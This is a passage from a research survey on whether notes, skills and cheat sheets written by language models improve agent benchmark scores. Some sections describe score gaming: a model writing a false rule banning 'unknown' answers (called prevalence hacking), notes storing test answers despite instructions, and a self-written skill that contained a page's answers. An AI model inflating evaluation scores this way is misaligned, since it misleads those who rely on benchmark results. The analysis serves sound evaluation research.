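The tasks differ between the two versions, so the results don't establish a trend from harmless notes to harmful ones. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026), which also uses the 87 tasks, reports that only 79 of them were in an earlier set of 86, and some of those 79 have new instructions, skills or environments.

In the later version, the agent starts with a writing session, in which it receives the task without the curated skills, along with Anthropic's official guide to writing skills. It may inspect the environment as far as it needs to understand the workflow, but it is told in the prompt not to solve the task. It then writes one or more skills for a fresh agent, which attempts the task in a new session without access to the first agent's reasoning. The first agent never learns whether its advice leads to a pass. This setup is close to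 testing what a model can write from its weights and the task description alone, except that the first agent also has access to the task's files.

Li and colleagues read a few transcripts to see what went wrong. They picked tasks with extreme differences between conditions, so the transcripts show what can happen but not how often. In one task, the agent had to work out the mass of a scanned object. The self-written skill listed as a "critical gotcha" that the file's coordinates were in millimetres, and included a script to convert them. In both runs, the solver used the script without question and submitted a mass that was wrong by a factor of a thousand, though every other step was correct. The curated skill warns against assuming millimetres. Ten days after the runs, the maintainers changed the test to accept the millimetre reading too, which suggests that the file was ambiguous. The skill's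 claim about units was a guess at a convention, as with the choice between "1" and "0", and the solver treated it as fact.

The clearest success was no better evidence that the model already had the task knowledge. For a task about repairing a web page, the writer had inspected the same environment in which the solver was later tested. The skill it wrote named the faulty components, listed every identifier that the tests check, and gave the order of the repairs. Opus 4.7 passed with this skill and failed with the curated one because the self-written skill contained the answers for that page.

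In 10 of 12 Codex and Gemini transcripts, there was no sign that the solver had listed, read or mentioned its notes. That can explain why a score didn't rise, but hardly why it fell by eleven points, since a solver that ignores its notes should do about as well as one without any. In one Claude Code run, writing the notes used up effort that should have gone into solving the task, but this can't have happened with the Codex and Gemini agents, which wrote their skills in advance. A few runs are missing from the records, but they could account for only about three points even for Gemini, which is missing the most. The most likely remaining explanations are bad notes in the unaudited transcripts and unrecorded differences between the two sets of runs. The results are good evidence that these agents gained nothing from their own skills, and weaker evidence that writing skills does harm.

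The curated skills show what the self-written ones were missing. They raised scores by 28.8 points in natural science, but only 11.6 in software engineering and 9.7 in mathematics and operations research. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to training data, which cover programming and mathematics better than specialised scientific procedures. These gains don't indicate how much skills would help on an average job, because reviewers rejected any of the 400 submitted tasks on which skills made no measurable difference.

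The flood-risk task gives reason to doubt that all of this is missing knowledge. Without skills, agents improvised their own statistics and passed 1.9% of the time. The pass rate rose to 68.5% with the curated skill, which named the method the US Geological Survey uses, the Log-Pearson Type III distribution, and the function calls needed to apply it. The method is in hydrology textbooks and public software documentation, so a large model's training data very probably included it. The agents may have lacked the judgement that this was the method to use. If so, the information was in the weights, and a model could in principle have written the same note for itself.

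### A benchmark where self-written skills help

Some agents do gain from skills written without feedback. Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillLearnBench*, assembled 20 tasks with 100 variants between them, adapting 17 of the tasks from *SkillsBench*. The writer receives the task instruction and one variant, and a solver then uses the resulting skills on all the variants. They compared four ways of writing:

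- In one-shot writing, the model writes the skills in a single pass.
- With self-feedback, it tries the task with its skills, reviews the attempt and revises them, without learning whether the attempt was right.
- With teacher feedback, it can put questions to another model after a failed attempt. The teacher has the human-written skills and gives directions without revealing their text.
- Skill Creator is a longer procedure, in which the model analyses the task, looks for special cases, writes the skills and runs automated checks on them.

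Six models wrote skills, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was always the solver. It passed 10.2% of the variants without skills and 74.5% with human-written skills. The table shows its percentage accuracy with each writer's skills.

| Writer | One-shot | Self-feedback | Teacher feedback | Skill Creator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.3 | 26.5 | 34.0 | 16.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38.8 | 31.3 | 34.8 | 19.5 |
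| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.2 | 31.5 | 34.0 | 30.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 19.3 | 31.5 | 15.2 | 22.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.7 | 27.7 | 29.0 | 38.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.3 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 36.8 |
| Average | 30.4 | 31.1 | 27.5 | 27.3 |

The best score is 38.8%, which closes about 45% of the gap between the score with no skills and the score with human-written skills. It is the highest of 24 results on a small set of tasks, so luck probably contributed. The average of all 24 results closes about 29% of the gap.

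The 38.8% is also the table's purest case of a model helping itself. Sonnet 4.6 wrote the skills in one pass, without feedback, and then used them itself, yet its accuracy rose by 28.7 points. Overfitting to the one variant it saw probably doesn't explain the gain, because Zhong and colleagues found that all four methods did about as well on the other variants. Under the inequality, the remaining explanations are recall and saved work, and there are signs of both. Sonnet used an average of 727,000 tokens on its attempts without skills and 321,000 with its own one-shot skills. Planning in advance apparently reduced trial and error considerably.

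Zhong and colleagues also measured how much of the necessary knowledge the writers put down. They had GPT-5-mini extract the key points of each task from the human-written skills and a successful run, then check how many of these points each set of notes supported. Human-written skills covered 92.8% of them. Sonnet's one-shot skills covered 50.3%, and one-shot skills from all six writers averaged 37.3%. The comparison favours the human text, since it was one of the sources of the key points. Even so, the notes lacked a large part of what the solver needed, and letting the model review its own attempts did not raise coverage, which was 36.6% with self-feedback.

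With Sonnet 4.6 as the writer, Zhong and colleagues extended both kinds of feedback to four rounds on office tasks such as form-filling. Under self-feedback, coverage stayed flat, and accuracy rose after the first revision and then fell sharply. Under teacher feedback, coverage rose after the first round and accuracy kept rising through the fourth. These results fit the information argument well, because the teacher could pass on parts of the human-written skills, while the model reviewing itself could only rearrange what it already had.

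In the table, teacher feedback averages 3.6 points below self-feedback, which seems to contradict this, but the gap comes from two of the six writers. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Gemini 3.1 Pro each did more than 16 points worse with a teacher, while the other four did better. The solver opened only 41% of the skills that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote with the teacher's help, compared with 75% of those from self-feedback, so the solver missed any new information in the rest. For Flash Lite, the rates were nearly equal, so its drop must have another cause.

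More material doesn't guarantee better notes either. When Zhong and colleagues showed the one-shot writer three variants of each office task instead of one, accuracy fell from 56.7% to 23.3%, and with five variants it was 27.8%. They suspect the writer left out useful details so that its advice would fit every variant. The office category is small, so these figures are imprecise.

On average, the skills Opus 4.6 wrote for Sonnet were no better than those Sonnet wrote for itself, even though a more capable model should have more knowledge to pass on. This suggests that the obstacle was often choosing what to write rather than how much the writer knew. The models also wrote almost only prose, while about a third of the human-written skills included scripts, which can do some of the solver's work instead of only describing it.

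Feedback was much the same in the self-written condition of *SkillsBench* and in Zhong and colleagues' one-shot condition, so it can't explain why the first produced no gain and the second a gain of about twenty points. The choice of tasks probably explains some of the difference. Zhong and colleagues admitted a task only if the agent failed at least half of ten attempts at each variant without a skill, and from the resulting baseline of 10%, scores had much more room to rise than to fall. Their solver also opened 71% of the one-shot skills on average, whereas many of the *SkillsBench* solvers apparently never opened theirs. The gain disappeared in the file-handling and command-line category, where Sonnet's pass rate was 16.7% without skills and between 4.2% and 15.3% with self-written ones.

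Scoring rules can also affect such comparisons. *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026), which tests four agents built on GPT-5.5 on both benchmarks, counts a task as failed if the agent wrote no skill for it. This rule penalizes an agent that writes notes only when it has something useful to put in them, even though a user could run that agent without notes on the other tasks.

### Creating an example and reading one

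If notes without feedback work mainly by prompting the solver to think in a useful way, then the writing itself might do some of the work, and a solver that only reads the result would miss that part. Gwak, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Not the Example, but the Process*, tested this with worked examples. They used two sets of mathematics problems, 1,319 from GSM8K and 5,000 from MATH, and compared three prompts:

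- Zero-shot: the model answers the test question directly.
- Integrated: within one prompt, the model makes up a related question, answers it and then answers the test question.
- Decoupled: the model receives a question and answer generated in this way as a ready-made example, without the request that led to it, and then answers the test question.

The last two prompts both place a self-generated example in the solver's context, and neither adds outside information. In the integrated prompt, the model has just created the example, while in the decoupled prompt it reads the example as given text.

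Averaged over five models, accuracy on GSM8K was 35.9% with the zero-shot prompt, 41.1% with the integrated prompt and 36.3% with the decoupled prompt. On MATH it was 26.6%, 31.4% and 28.6%. The decoupled prompt, in which the model reads a finished example, therefore gave less than a tenth of the integrated prompt's gain on GSM8K and about two fifths of it on MATH. Every model scored highest with the integrated prompt on both benchmarks. With the decoupled prompt, GPT-4o on MATH and Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K scored slightly lower than with the zero-shot prompt.

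Adding examples did not close the gap. With Llama-3.3-70B on GSM8K, going from one example to four raised the integrated score from 35.2% to 38.2%, while the decoupled score fell from 33.6% to 32.4%. Gwak and colleagues also measured attention, which is how heavily a model weights earlier tokens, in Llama-3.1-8B. The model gave more weight to the example when it had just created the example itself, and more to the test question when it had received the example ready-made. This shows that the model processes the two prompts differently, but not that the difference in attention causes the difference in accuracy.

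The low baselines are a reason for caution. GPT-4.1 scored 48.8% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems that models of its class solve almost completely when they write out their working. The zero-shot prompt probably drew short answers with little reasoning, so part of the integrated prompt's gain may come from getting the model to write out any solution at all. The five models are also old, and current reasoning models work at length before answering without being prompted to. The experiment still bears directly on notes, because a solver with notes is in the decoupled position. It reads text from an earlier session, which fits the current question less closely than an example made up for that question would.

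### Lessons from a model's own solutions

Mathematics is where the information argument should matter least, since a problem statement normally determines its answer. Studies of notes in mathematics nonetheless disagree.

In *Notes to Self*, Liu, Li and Dubrawski (2026) had a model extract short abstractions, such as strategies and warnings, from model-written solutions to the MATH training problems. The abstractions went into a searchable library. In one set of experiments the extracting model was a stronger teacher, and in another it was the model that had written the solutions. The solver did better on benchmarks of mathematical and logical reasoning when its prompt included relevant abstractions, and the self-extracted ones worked as well as the teacher's.

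Both extractors in that last experiment read the same solutions, so if the useful content was already there, a teacher had little to add. This explanation fits the result better than the idea that a model can teach itself anything a stronger model could teach it. The result then resembles the one with Opus and Sonnet, where a stronger writer was no great advantage. The training problems of MATH also come with correct solutions, so researchers can mark a model's attempts before a writer draws lessons from them. Doing so gives the writer outside information, even if the model writes every word of the notes.

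Dorovatas, Kalaj and Aljundi (2026), in *Continual Self-Improvement with Lightweight Experiential Latent Memories*, reached a much less favourable conclusion about text memories. In their setting, problems arrive one at a time without answers, and the model must learn from each before seeing the next. They report that storing past solutions, or summaries of them, gave negligible improvements on hard mathematics benchmarks, even when the model reflected on its solutions first. In their view, a stored solution is too specific to carry over to another problem because it is a sample of what the model did once.

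Their alternative doesn't use correct answers either. The model attempts a problem many times, and the most common final answer stands in for the right one. Training then rewards attempts that reach this answer, but it adjusts only a short string of numerical vectors, not the model's weights. The system can later place these vectors in front of a similar problem as a memory. Suppose the model makes 16 attempts, of which six give the right answer and ten give ten different wrong ones. The right answer wins the vote even though most attempts fail, because no wrong answer appears more than once. The information was already in the model, but it takes many attempts to reveal it. If most attempts share a misconception, the vote selects a wrong answer instead.

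Dorovatas and colleagues found that these trained memories clearly outperformed both stored text and the model without memories. The vote uses only the model's own answers, so a lack of outside information can't be the whole reason that the text memories helped so little. A written summary of one attempt seems a poor way to capture what many attempts contain. However, their full system also uses a verifier to choose between the answers with and without the memory, and some of its gain may come from that choice.

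Other researchers still think text can work in this setting. Xu, Sordoni and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Learning with an Evolving Library*, propose a library of skills and insights that a model builds from its own attempts, without external supervision or changes to its weights. The inequality doesn't rule out gains from such a library, but it means they have to come from better use of what the model and the questions already contain. Dynamic Cheatsheet, which also works without labels, had mixed results on school mathematics exams.

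### How much feedback explains

Gains are most dependable when the model writing the notes learns whether an attempt succeeded. In *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, agents save their own successful runs and reuse them as examples. Success rose from 73% to 89% on the household chores of ALFWorld, from 55% to 64% on the crafting game Wordcraft and from 75% to 79% on database queries. These gains were larger than those from replacing GPT-4o mini with the bigger GPT-4o. In *Experiential Reflective Learning for Self-Improving LLM Agents*, a model writes heuristics based on its runs and their outcomes. These notes raised the success rate on the agent benchmark Gaia2 by 7.8% over a standard agent.

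A pass or fail result contains at most one bit, but that is enough to account for a gain of 16 points because the agent supplies the procedures itself. An agent that succeeds at 73% of household tasks already produces many complete, working procedures, mixed in with others that fail. The result identifies which ones are worth keeping. The notes then contain only procedures the agent could already carry out, but they also record which of its attempts were right, which it could not have known without the results.

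This also explains why, without labels, ACE, the playbook method, kept most of its offline gain on app tasks but almost none on financial tagging, where nothing signals a wrong tag. When feedback is missing, the model writing the notes has to judge its work using the same weights that produced the mistakes.

Feedback does not explain all of the results. Sonnet 4.6 gained 28.7 points from its own one-shot skills without feedback, which makes sense if the tasks called for planning that the solver could do but usually skipped. Two of the Gemini writers did far worse with a knowledgeable teacher than on their own. A teacher's knowledge may not help if the writer records it incorrectly or the solver doesn't use the notes.

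How much self-written notes help also depends on the kind of task. *Self-Evolving GPT* (2024), which describes an early system that collected experience from its own practice, warns that such experience might help less with factual questions than with skills like mathematical reasoning. The inequality explains why. A model can practise long division until it finds a reliable way to set out the steps, but practice cannot produce a date that is in neither its weights nor its prompt.

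Feedback is hardest to obtain for tacit judgement, which experts use without being able to state all its rules. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to pick the better AI safety research proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. None of the models had self-written notes, so it is an open question whether a list of criteria in the prompt would narrow the gap.

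## How can notes raise a score by fitting the dataset?

A writer that sees labelled items can learn the task from them. It can also pick up patterns that hold only in that dataset, like the invented rule that long arguments are usually invalid. Notes can raise a score on one dataset in at least four ways without making the solver better at the task. They can describe clues that the item-writers left behind, change how often the solver gives each answer, score highest among many versions by luck, or contain the answers themselves.

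### Clues left by the item-writers

Researchers studied such clues in 2018 on a task called natural-language inference. The model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis definitely true ("entailment"), definitely false ("contradiction") or neither ("neutral"). For a dataset called SNLI, crowd workers received a photo caption as the premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label.

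Natural language inference datasets test whether a model can tell if one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. Without the other sentence, the classifier should have done no better than always giving the most common label, which scores 34.3% on the SNLI dataset, but it scored 67.0%. On MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied texts, it scored about 53%, against 35% for the most common label. A test like this, with part of each question removed, is called a partial-input baseline. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak and colleagues (2018) found that hypotheses in several datasets contained similar clues to the correct label.

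The clues came from the workers' shortcuts. To contradict a caption, workers often added "not" or "nobody", or wrote that somebody was sleeping. For neutral hypotheses, which might or might not be true, they added a purpose, such as saying that a woman was selling bamboo sticks to provide for her family. For entailment, they made the caption vaguer, changing a dog to an animal or a beach to "outdoors". The guidelines may have encouraged this, because their sample entailment for a caption about two dogs in a field was that there are animals outdoors. Length was also a clue, since half of the hypotheses with twelve or more words were neutral.

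Gururangan and colleagues call these clues annotation artefacts. They found that models with access to both sentences also did much better where the artefacts pointed to the right label. The best of three models scored 86.5% on SNLI overall, with 93.4% on the items that the hypothesis-only classifier got right and 72.7% on those it got wrong. Some items in the second group may be harder for other reasons too, so the gap doesn't measure the artefacts' effect exactly.

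McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a test called HANS to check whether models were using three shallow rules. One rule is that a premise entails any hypothesis made up of words from the premise. It wrongly implies that "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The doctor paid the actor". But in MultiNLI's training data, 2,158 examples support the rule and only 261 contradict it, so it is right 89% of the time when it applies. HANS has equal numbers of supporting and contradicting examples for each rule. They tested four models trained on MultiNLI, including BERT, one of the best of its day. All four were almost always right when the answer was "entailment", but when it wasn't, their accuracy was mostly below 10%, although guessing would have given 50%.

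Those models had absorbed the rules into their weights, where nobody could read them. A language model that writes notes could put the same rule in one sentence: "If every word of the second sentence also appears in the first, answer 'entailment'." If the solver always follows this and the note changes nothing else, its effect on the score is

gain = c × (r − b),

where c is the share of items to which the rule applies, r is how often the rule is right on them, and b is how often the solver is right on them without the notes. Suppose the rule applies to 20% of the items in a test and the solver gets 80% of those right unaided. With the rule right 89% of the time, as in MultiNLI, the gain is 0.2 × (89 − 80) = 1.8 points. With the rule right half the time, as in HANS, the same sentence costs 0.2 × (80 − 50) = 6 points.

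The formula also limits how much a page of notes can raise a score this way. Gururangan and colleagues point out that even the words that best predict a label are not very frequent, so a rule about "nobody" affects few items. Their classifier could combine thousands of weak clues, while a readable page of notes has room for perhaps a few dozen.

### Do models write rules like these?

Language models can write such rules when asked. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) gave a model unlabelled examples from MultiNLI and asked for surface patterns that recur but are not logically necessary for the task. For each pattern, the model wrote a description and a line of code to detect it. A program then compared the patterns with the labels and kept the ten best predictors. Three of the ten are versions of the word-overlap rule, and others concern negation in the hypothesis and the hypothesis's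 length. Together, these patterns cover the main findings of 2018 and 2019.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the model was asked for shallow patterns and had probably read about these famous ones in training. A model asked to write helpful advice might leave them out or list them as things to avoid.

The experiments in *RuleChef* (Kovács, Verdha and Recski, 2026) are closer to ordinary note-writing because the model saw labelled examples and had to write rules that work. The task was to find personal information in court decisions, and the rules were search patterns that a program runs without a language model. The rules were scored by F1, which combines the share of matches that are right with the share of targets found. On dates, quantities and reference numbers, the model's first set of rules scored 74.2. After the model revised them to fix the failures it was shown, the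 score fell to 63.2. When the system kept only the revisions that also worked on separate data, the score was 83.5. Kovács and colleagues conclude that without this check, the rules gradually come to fit the failures the model is shown. On names of people, places and organisations, however, even unchecked revisions raised the score from 7.4 to 38.2. These scores come from single runs, and repeated runs vary by about three points.

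Prompts can come to fit a dataset in the same way. In *TextReg*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied TextGrad, a method in which one model criticises another's answers and rewrites its prompt. Over twelve rewrites, based on 36 examples, the average prompt grew from 41 tokens to 351. On new items from one source task, which involves tracking three objects as people swap them, accuracy rose from 84.5% to 89.8%. On seven-object versions of this task and a similar one, accuracy fell from 42.0% to 39.8%. Fu and colleagues attribute the drop to a build-up of narrow rules, and give the example of an instruction to count tomatoes as vegetables and not as fruit. But the evidence for the drop is weak, because accuracy on the seven-object versions was still 43.2% after nine rewrites, and different models solved the two sets of items.

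Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, looked for overfitting and didn't find it. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite a prompt a hundred times, reusing the same 30 training questions. Accuracy on those questions was about the same at the end as after the first ten rewrites. In another experiment, they gave Claude wrong answers to learn from, and the resulting prompts did not do significantly worse on the test than prompts based on the right answers. They suspect that the rewrites mostly improve the answer format and the general approach, and seldom include anything learned from a particular question.

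In the experiments with TextGrad and with Claude, each rewrite used only three questions, too few to reveal a tendency in the dataset. When GPT-4.1 wrote the film sheet with its list of frequent answers, it had 150 labelled items in its prompt, so it could count how often each answer appeared.

Newer datasets also contain clues to the label. Ravuru and Srivastava applied their method to RewardBench2, which tests whether a model can tell better replies from worse ones. In its safety section, apologetic refusals had the same label every time they occurred. Datasets written by language models have this problem as well. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) describes three such inference datasets, and hypothesis-only classifiers beat the most-common-label baseline on them too. Classifiers trained on these datasets also did much better on one another's data than on human-written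 SNLI, so different models seem to leave similar clues.

It can be hard to tell whether a clue belongs to the dataset or to the task. In film reviews, words like "terrible" predict a negative label because they express the opinion being classified. Gururangan and colleagues make a similar point about "animal", since a good solver needs to know that a dog is an animal. Dataset owners also can't remove such clues just by deleting the easy items. If they delete every contradiction containing "no", the remaining items with "no" are mostly neutral or entailed, so the word becomes a clue to those labels instead.

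### Changing how often the solver gives each answer

Notes can also raise a score by making the solver more willing to give the common answer. In a test of true and false statements, let p be the share of statements that are true. The solver's recall on true items is the share of true statements it calls true, and its recall on false items is the share of false statements it calls false. Then

accuracy = p × (recall on true items) + (1 − p) × (recall on false items).

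Suppose that without notes, the solver's recall is 80% on true items and 40% on false ones. Its notes include the sentence "A statement that you cannot confirm is usually false", and with them the two recalls become 40% and 80%. The effect on accuracy depends entirely on the mix of items:

| Share of true items | Without notes | With notes | Always answering "false" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 54% | 66% | 65% |
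| 50% | 60% | 60% | 50% |
| 65% | 66% | 54% | 35% |

In the first row, for example, 35% of the test items are true. Accuracy is 0.35 × 80 + 0.65 × 40 = 54% without notes and 0.35 × 40 + 0.65 × 80 = 66% with them, a gain of twelve points. The same notes don't change accuracy on a balanced test, and they lower it by twelve points when 65% of the items are true.

The solver has not become better at telling true statements from false ones. Without notes, it calls 80% of the true statements true, but also 60% of the false ones. With notes, it calls 40% of the true statements true and 20% of the false ones. The difference is 20 points both times. A program that ignores the statements and always answers "false" would score 65% (last column), one point below the solver's 66% with notes.

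Melcer and colleagues found a real case of this in one of their best prompts for Web of Lies. In these puzzles, people make claims about who is lying, and the solver must say whether three of them tell the truth, answering yes, no or unknown for each. Claude's prompt includes the statement that the puzzles "are ALWAYS designed to have definitive answers", so the solver should never accept "unknown" too soon. This is false, because sometimes nobody can determine whether a person is lying. But such cases are uncommon, and Claude was usually wrong when it answered "unknown". Melcer and colleagues tested the prompt's eight parts separately and found that this part affected accuracy. They call the trick prevalence hacking.

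They also traced where the false claim came from. In this run, a second copy of the model acted as a critic and judged the solver's answers without seeing the right ones. The solver had answered "unknown" throughout one batch of puzzles. The critic claimed that one puzzle had a definite answer for all three people, although one person's status was undetermined. The model then generalised this mistake to all such puzzles in its feedback on the answers, repeated it in its feedback on the prompt, and wrote it into the prompt.

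When the model learned from the true answers instead, it usually wrote milder and more accurate advice, such as trying several approaches before concluding "unknown". Solvers often followed this advice only partly and gave up early, so they scored lower than solvers given the false rule.

Shifted guessing may not explain all of that advantage. The same part of the prompt includes useful techniques, such as assuming that a person lies and looking for a contradiction, and an instruction to keep going. A solver that works longer will solve more puzzles properly. Melcer and colleagues removed or kept whole parts of the prompt, so their test can't separate the effect of the extra work from that of the ban on "unknown". Recall on the puzzles whose right answer includes an "unknown" would help show how much harm the ban does.

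The more unequal the mix of answers in a dataset, the more an overall score can hide poor results on the rare ones. *Empirical Evaluation of Machine Learning for Cloud Cryptojacking Detection* (2026) reports a detector's results on a dataset where attacks were rare. Its F1 was 0.97 when averaged over normal and attack traffic in proportion to their numbers, but only 0.59 on the attacks. On a nearly balanced dataset, the two figures were almost the same.

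Knowing how common each answer is can still be useful. If 35% of the statements the solver goes on to face are true, the twelve extra points are a real gain, and a sensible person with the same weak evidence would also lean towards "false". But the gain is specific to that mix of true and false statements, and a benchmark's mix is often just its designer's choice. A note that shifts answers in the wrong direction lowers the score, as the AppWorld rule to always include an answer did.

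### Choosing the best of many versions

Developers usually try several wordings, models and sets of examples when producing notes, and keep the version with the highest score. If they report that score, part of the gain is luck.

Suppose forty cheat sheets are all equally good, and with any of them the solver would get 60% of all possible items right. A developer tries each sheet on 50 items. The scores will differ by chance, with a standard deviation of

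√(0.6 × 0.4 / 50) = 0.069, or 6.9 percentage points.

If the errors are independent, the forty scores are like forty draws from a bell curve, and the highest of forty such draws is on average 2.16 standard deviations above the mean. The expected best score is therefore

60 + 2.16 × 6.9 ≈ 75%.

If the solver also scores 60% without notes, the winning sheet will appear to add about fifteen points even though it has no effect. On fresh items, the solver's expected score with that sheet is 60%. With 400 items, the standard deviation is 2.4 points and the expected best score is about 65%. The table gives the expected best score for other numbers of sheets.

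| Sheets tried | 50 items | 400 items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 5 | 68% | 63% |
| 10 | 71% | 64% |
| 40 | 75% | 65% |
| 100 | 77% | 66% |

Most of the inflation comes from the first few sheets tried. Choosing the best-scoring of five sheets inflates the score on a 50-item test by an expected eight points, and going from 40 sheets to 100 adds only about two more. The count has to include every version that was scored and discarded, which published results don't always include.

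In practice the effect is usually smaller, because the errors are not independent. Developers normally try all the sheets on the same items with the same solver, and some items are easy or hard whichever sheet is used. An easy set of items raises every score, so it doesn't help one sheet to win. If ρ is the correlation between the scores of any two sheets, the expected excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With a correlation of 0.75, it is half as large, and the best of forty sheets on 50 items scores about 67.5% instead of 75%. If the notes have no effect on the solver's answers, all forty scores are the same and choosing the best sheet doesn't raise the score.

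Single rules have the same problem as whole sheets. The survey *From Reasoning to Learning* (2025) describes methods in which a model proposes several rules as programs, runs them on the examples, and discards or refines them until one fits every example. With ten yes-or-no examples, a rule that answers at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of fitting them all. Among 1,000 unrelated random rules, there is a 62% chance that at least one will fit. With twenty examples, that chance falls to about 0.1%. A model's proposals are much better than random, but a perfect fit to a handful of examples is still poor evidence for a rule.

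Kovács and colleagues had a rule of this kind for finding quantities. It made two matches in their checking data, both correct, so its measured precision was 100%. On the test it scored an F1 of 5.7 because it also matched case numbers such as 1432/03. Prompt-writing methods in general are known to be weak when samples are small. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) points out that when data are scarce, a prompt's measured score can be unreliable and overfitting is common.

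Real versions differ in quality, so selection finds better ones as well as luckier ones. In Melcer and colleagues' main experiments with selection on Web of Lies, Claude wrote three new prompts at each of ten steps, and a prompt replaced the current one only if it did better on 50 validation puzzles. Testing thirty candidates on 50 puzzles is close to the invented example, but the researchers measured final accuracy on 120 other puzzles, so luck in the selection could not inflate it. In a follow-up, they varied the number of new prompts per step from one to five. With five, the final prompts did significantly better than when each new prompt automatically replaced the old one, but with one they did not. Trying more candidates had produced prompts that worked better on new puzzles of the same kind.

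The new puzzles came from the same collection, though, and "unknown" was presumably about as rare among them. A prompt that bans "unknown" would be selected and then do well on the test too. Testing on held-out items removes the luck of choosing among many versions, but if the items come from the same source, any gain from artefacts or shifted guessing remains. Zhang, Xu and colleagues' ACE notes for IFBench produced a large gain on the validation items that almost vanished on the test items, so the notes had fitted something that the two sets did not share.

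### Storing the answers

The simplest way to fit a dataset is to write down its answers, and a short document has room for them. A ten-kilobyte sheet holds about 1,700 words of English, or 10,000 characters. At eight bits per character, that is 80,000 bits. The answers to 1,000 true-or-false items need only 1,000 bits, one eightieth of the capacity.

The solver also has to recognise each item. If the items are numbered and always come in the same order, a one-kilobyte string of 1,000 letters is enough, with T for true and F for false. If the order varies, each answer needs a label. A ten-kilobyte sheet has room for ten characters per item, for example eight from an unusual word in the statement, one for the answer and one for a line break. If only 350 of the statements are true, the sheet can list just those, with 28 characters each, and an instruction to answer false for the rest.

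Such a sheet would be easy to spot, but a few stored answers among sensible advice would not. If the notes hold answers to a share f of the items and the solver gets a share a of the others right, its accuracy is

f + (1 − f) × a.

With a baseline of 60% and answers to a tenth of the items, the score is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 64%. Four points is a respectable gain by the standards of this field. Honda and colleagues' average improvement over eight worked examples was 2.9 points. (They tested on different items from those the writer saw, so this isn't an explanation of their result.)

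A writer can store test answers in its notes only if it has seen them, which happens when the same items are used to improve the notes and to report the score. *Simplicity is Enough* (2026) describes an agent that improves prompts by comparing a solver's failed answers with the expected ones. Its instructions are to extract methods and never to put inputs or expected outputs from the evaluation set in the prompt. The ban makes sense because the agent has both in its context as it writes. But it is only an instruction, and a model can break it without copying an item word for word. For example, the rule about tomatoes is phrased as general advice, but in a small test it might give the answer to exactly one question.

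The list of film titles in GPT-4.1's cheat sheet is a milder form of storage. It records which answers were frequent in the 150 examples but doesn't match any title to a question. The list helps on new items if the same popular films are often the right answers.

### Leaks between test items

Online notes are updated during the test, so they can carry answers from one item to another when the test contains near-duplicates, such as the same word problem with different names. Suppose a test has 100 items in 50 such pairs, and the solver gets 60% right without notes. After each item, the writer sees the right answer and records it. The solver still gets 60% of the first items in each pair right. If it then recognises every second item and copies the recorded answer, it gets all 50 of those right and scores 80% overall, though it may have learned nothing that would help it solve a new problem.

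Without labels, the writer can record only the solver's own answer. If the solver copies that answer to the second item, it gets both right or both wrong, and the total stays at 60%. So near-duplicates are mainly a concern when online notes draw on right answers or some other check of the solver's work. ACE's online notes for tagging financial reports did much better with labels than without. Some of that difference will come from real lessons about the tags, but it would also include any answers carried over between similar sentences.

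Answers can also leak through the way a test is built. *Caching for the Future* (2026) introduces a benchmark for agents' memory and lists the faults an audit found in its first version. The wording of some questions about whether a stored fact had changed gave away the answer, and some test instances shared a pool of memories. The designers rewrote the questions to ask only whether the fact had changed, and gave each instance its own pool. They say both faults would have materially inflated the baseline scores. Such a leak can make notes look less useful than they are, because a solver that already gets the answers from the questions has little to gain from notes.

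Recognising a repeated question is useful in some jobs. A help desk gets the same few questions every day, and notes that store good replies save work and prevent mistakes. A test with the same rate of repetition would measure that benefit fairly. But most benchmarks are meant to measure how a solver does on questions it hasn't seen, so an answer copied from an earlier item counts as a leak.

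## What did a competition to write cheat sheets for algebra problems show?

In March 2026, the mathematicians Damek Davis and Terence Tao turned the cheat-sheet method of Honda and colleagues into a public contest, the Mathematics Distillation Challenge. Tao announced it on the blog What's new, in *Mathematics Distillation Challenge* (2026). The task was a type of true-or-false algebra problem, and mathematicians had already settled 22 million of these problems. Contestants submitted sheets of at most 10 kilobytes, which the organisers tested on three fixed solvers. The aim was to measure how much of those 22 million results a short, readable sheet could hold. The SAIR Foundation, where Tao is on the board, hosted the contest and paid for the computing.

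People wrote the sheets, often with help from models, so the contest provides evidence about what notes can do for a solver but little about whether a model can write good notes for itself.

### Magmas and implications

A magma is a set with an operation that combines any two of its elements into an element of the same set. The integers with addition are a magma, and so are the integers with subtraction. The operation needs no other properties, so the order of the elements and the position of the brackets can matter. A law is an equation that must hold whichever elements replace its letters. The law x * y = y * x, where * is the operation, holds for addition but not for subtraction.

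One law implies another if every magma that obeys the first also obeys the second. SAIR's *Mathematics Distillation Challenge*, the rulebook for the contest's second stage, gives the example that x = x * y implies x = x * x. The first law holds for every y, and setting y to x gives the second law.

*Rózsa* (Kissas, 2026) gives an example of a false implication, that x * x = x implies x * y = y * x. It fails on the set {0, 1} when a * b is always a. The first law holds because 0 * 0 = 0 and 1 * 1 = 1, but the second fails because 0 * 1 = 0 and 1 * 0 = 1. One magma like this, called a counterexample, is enough to show that an implication is false.

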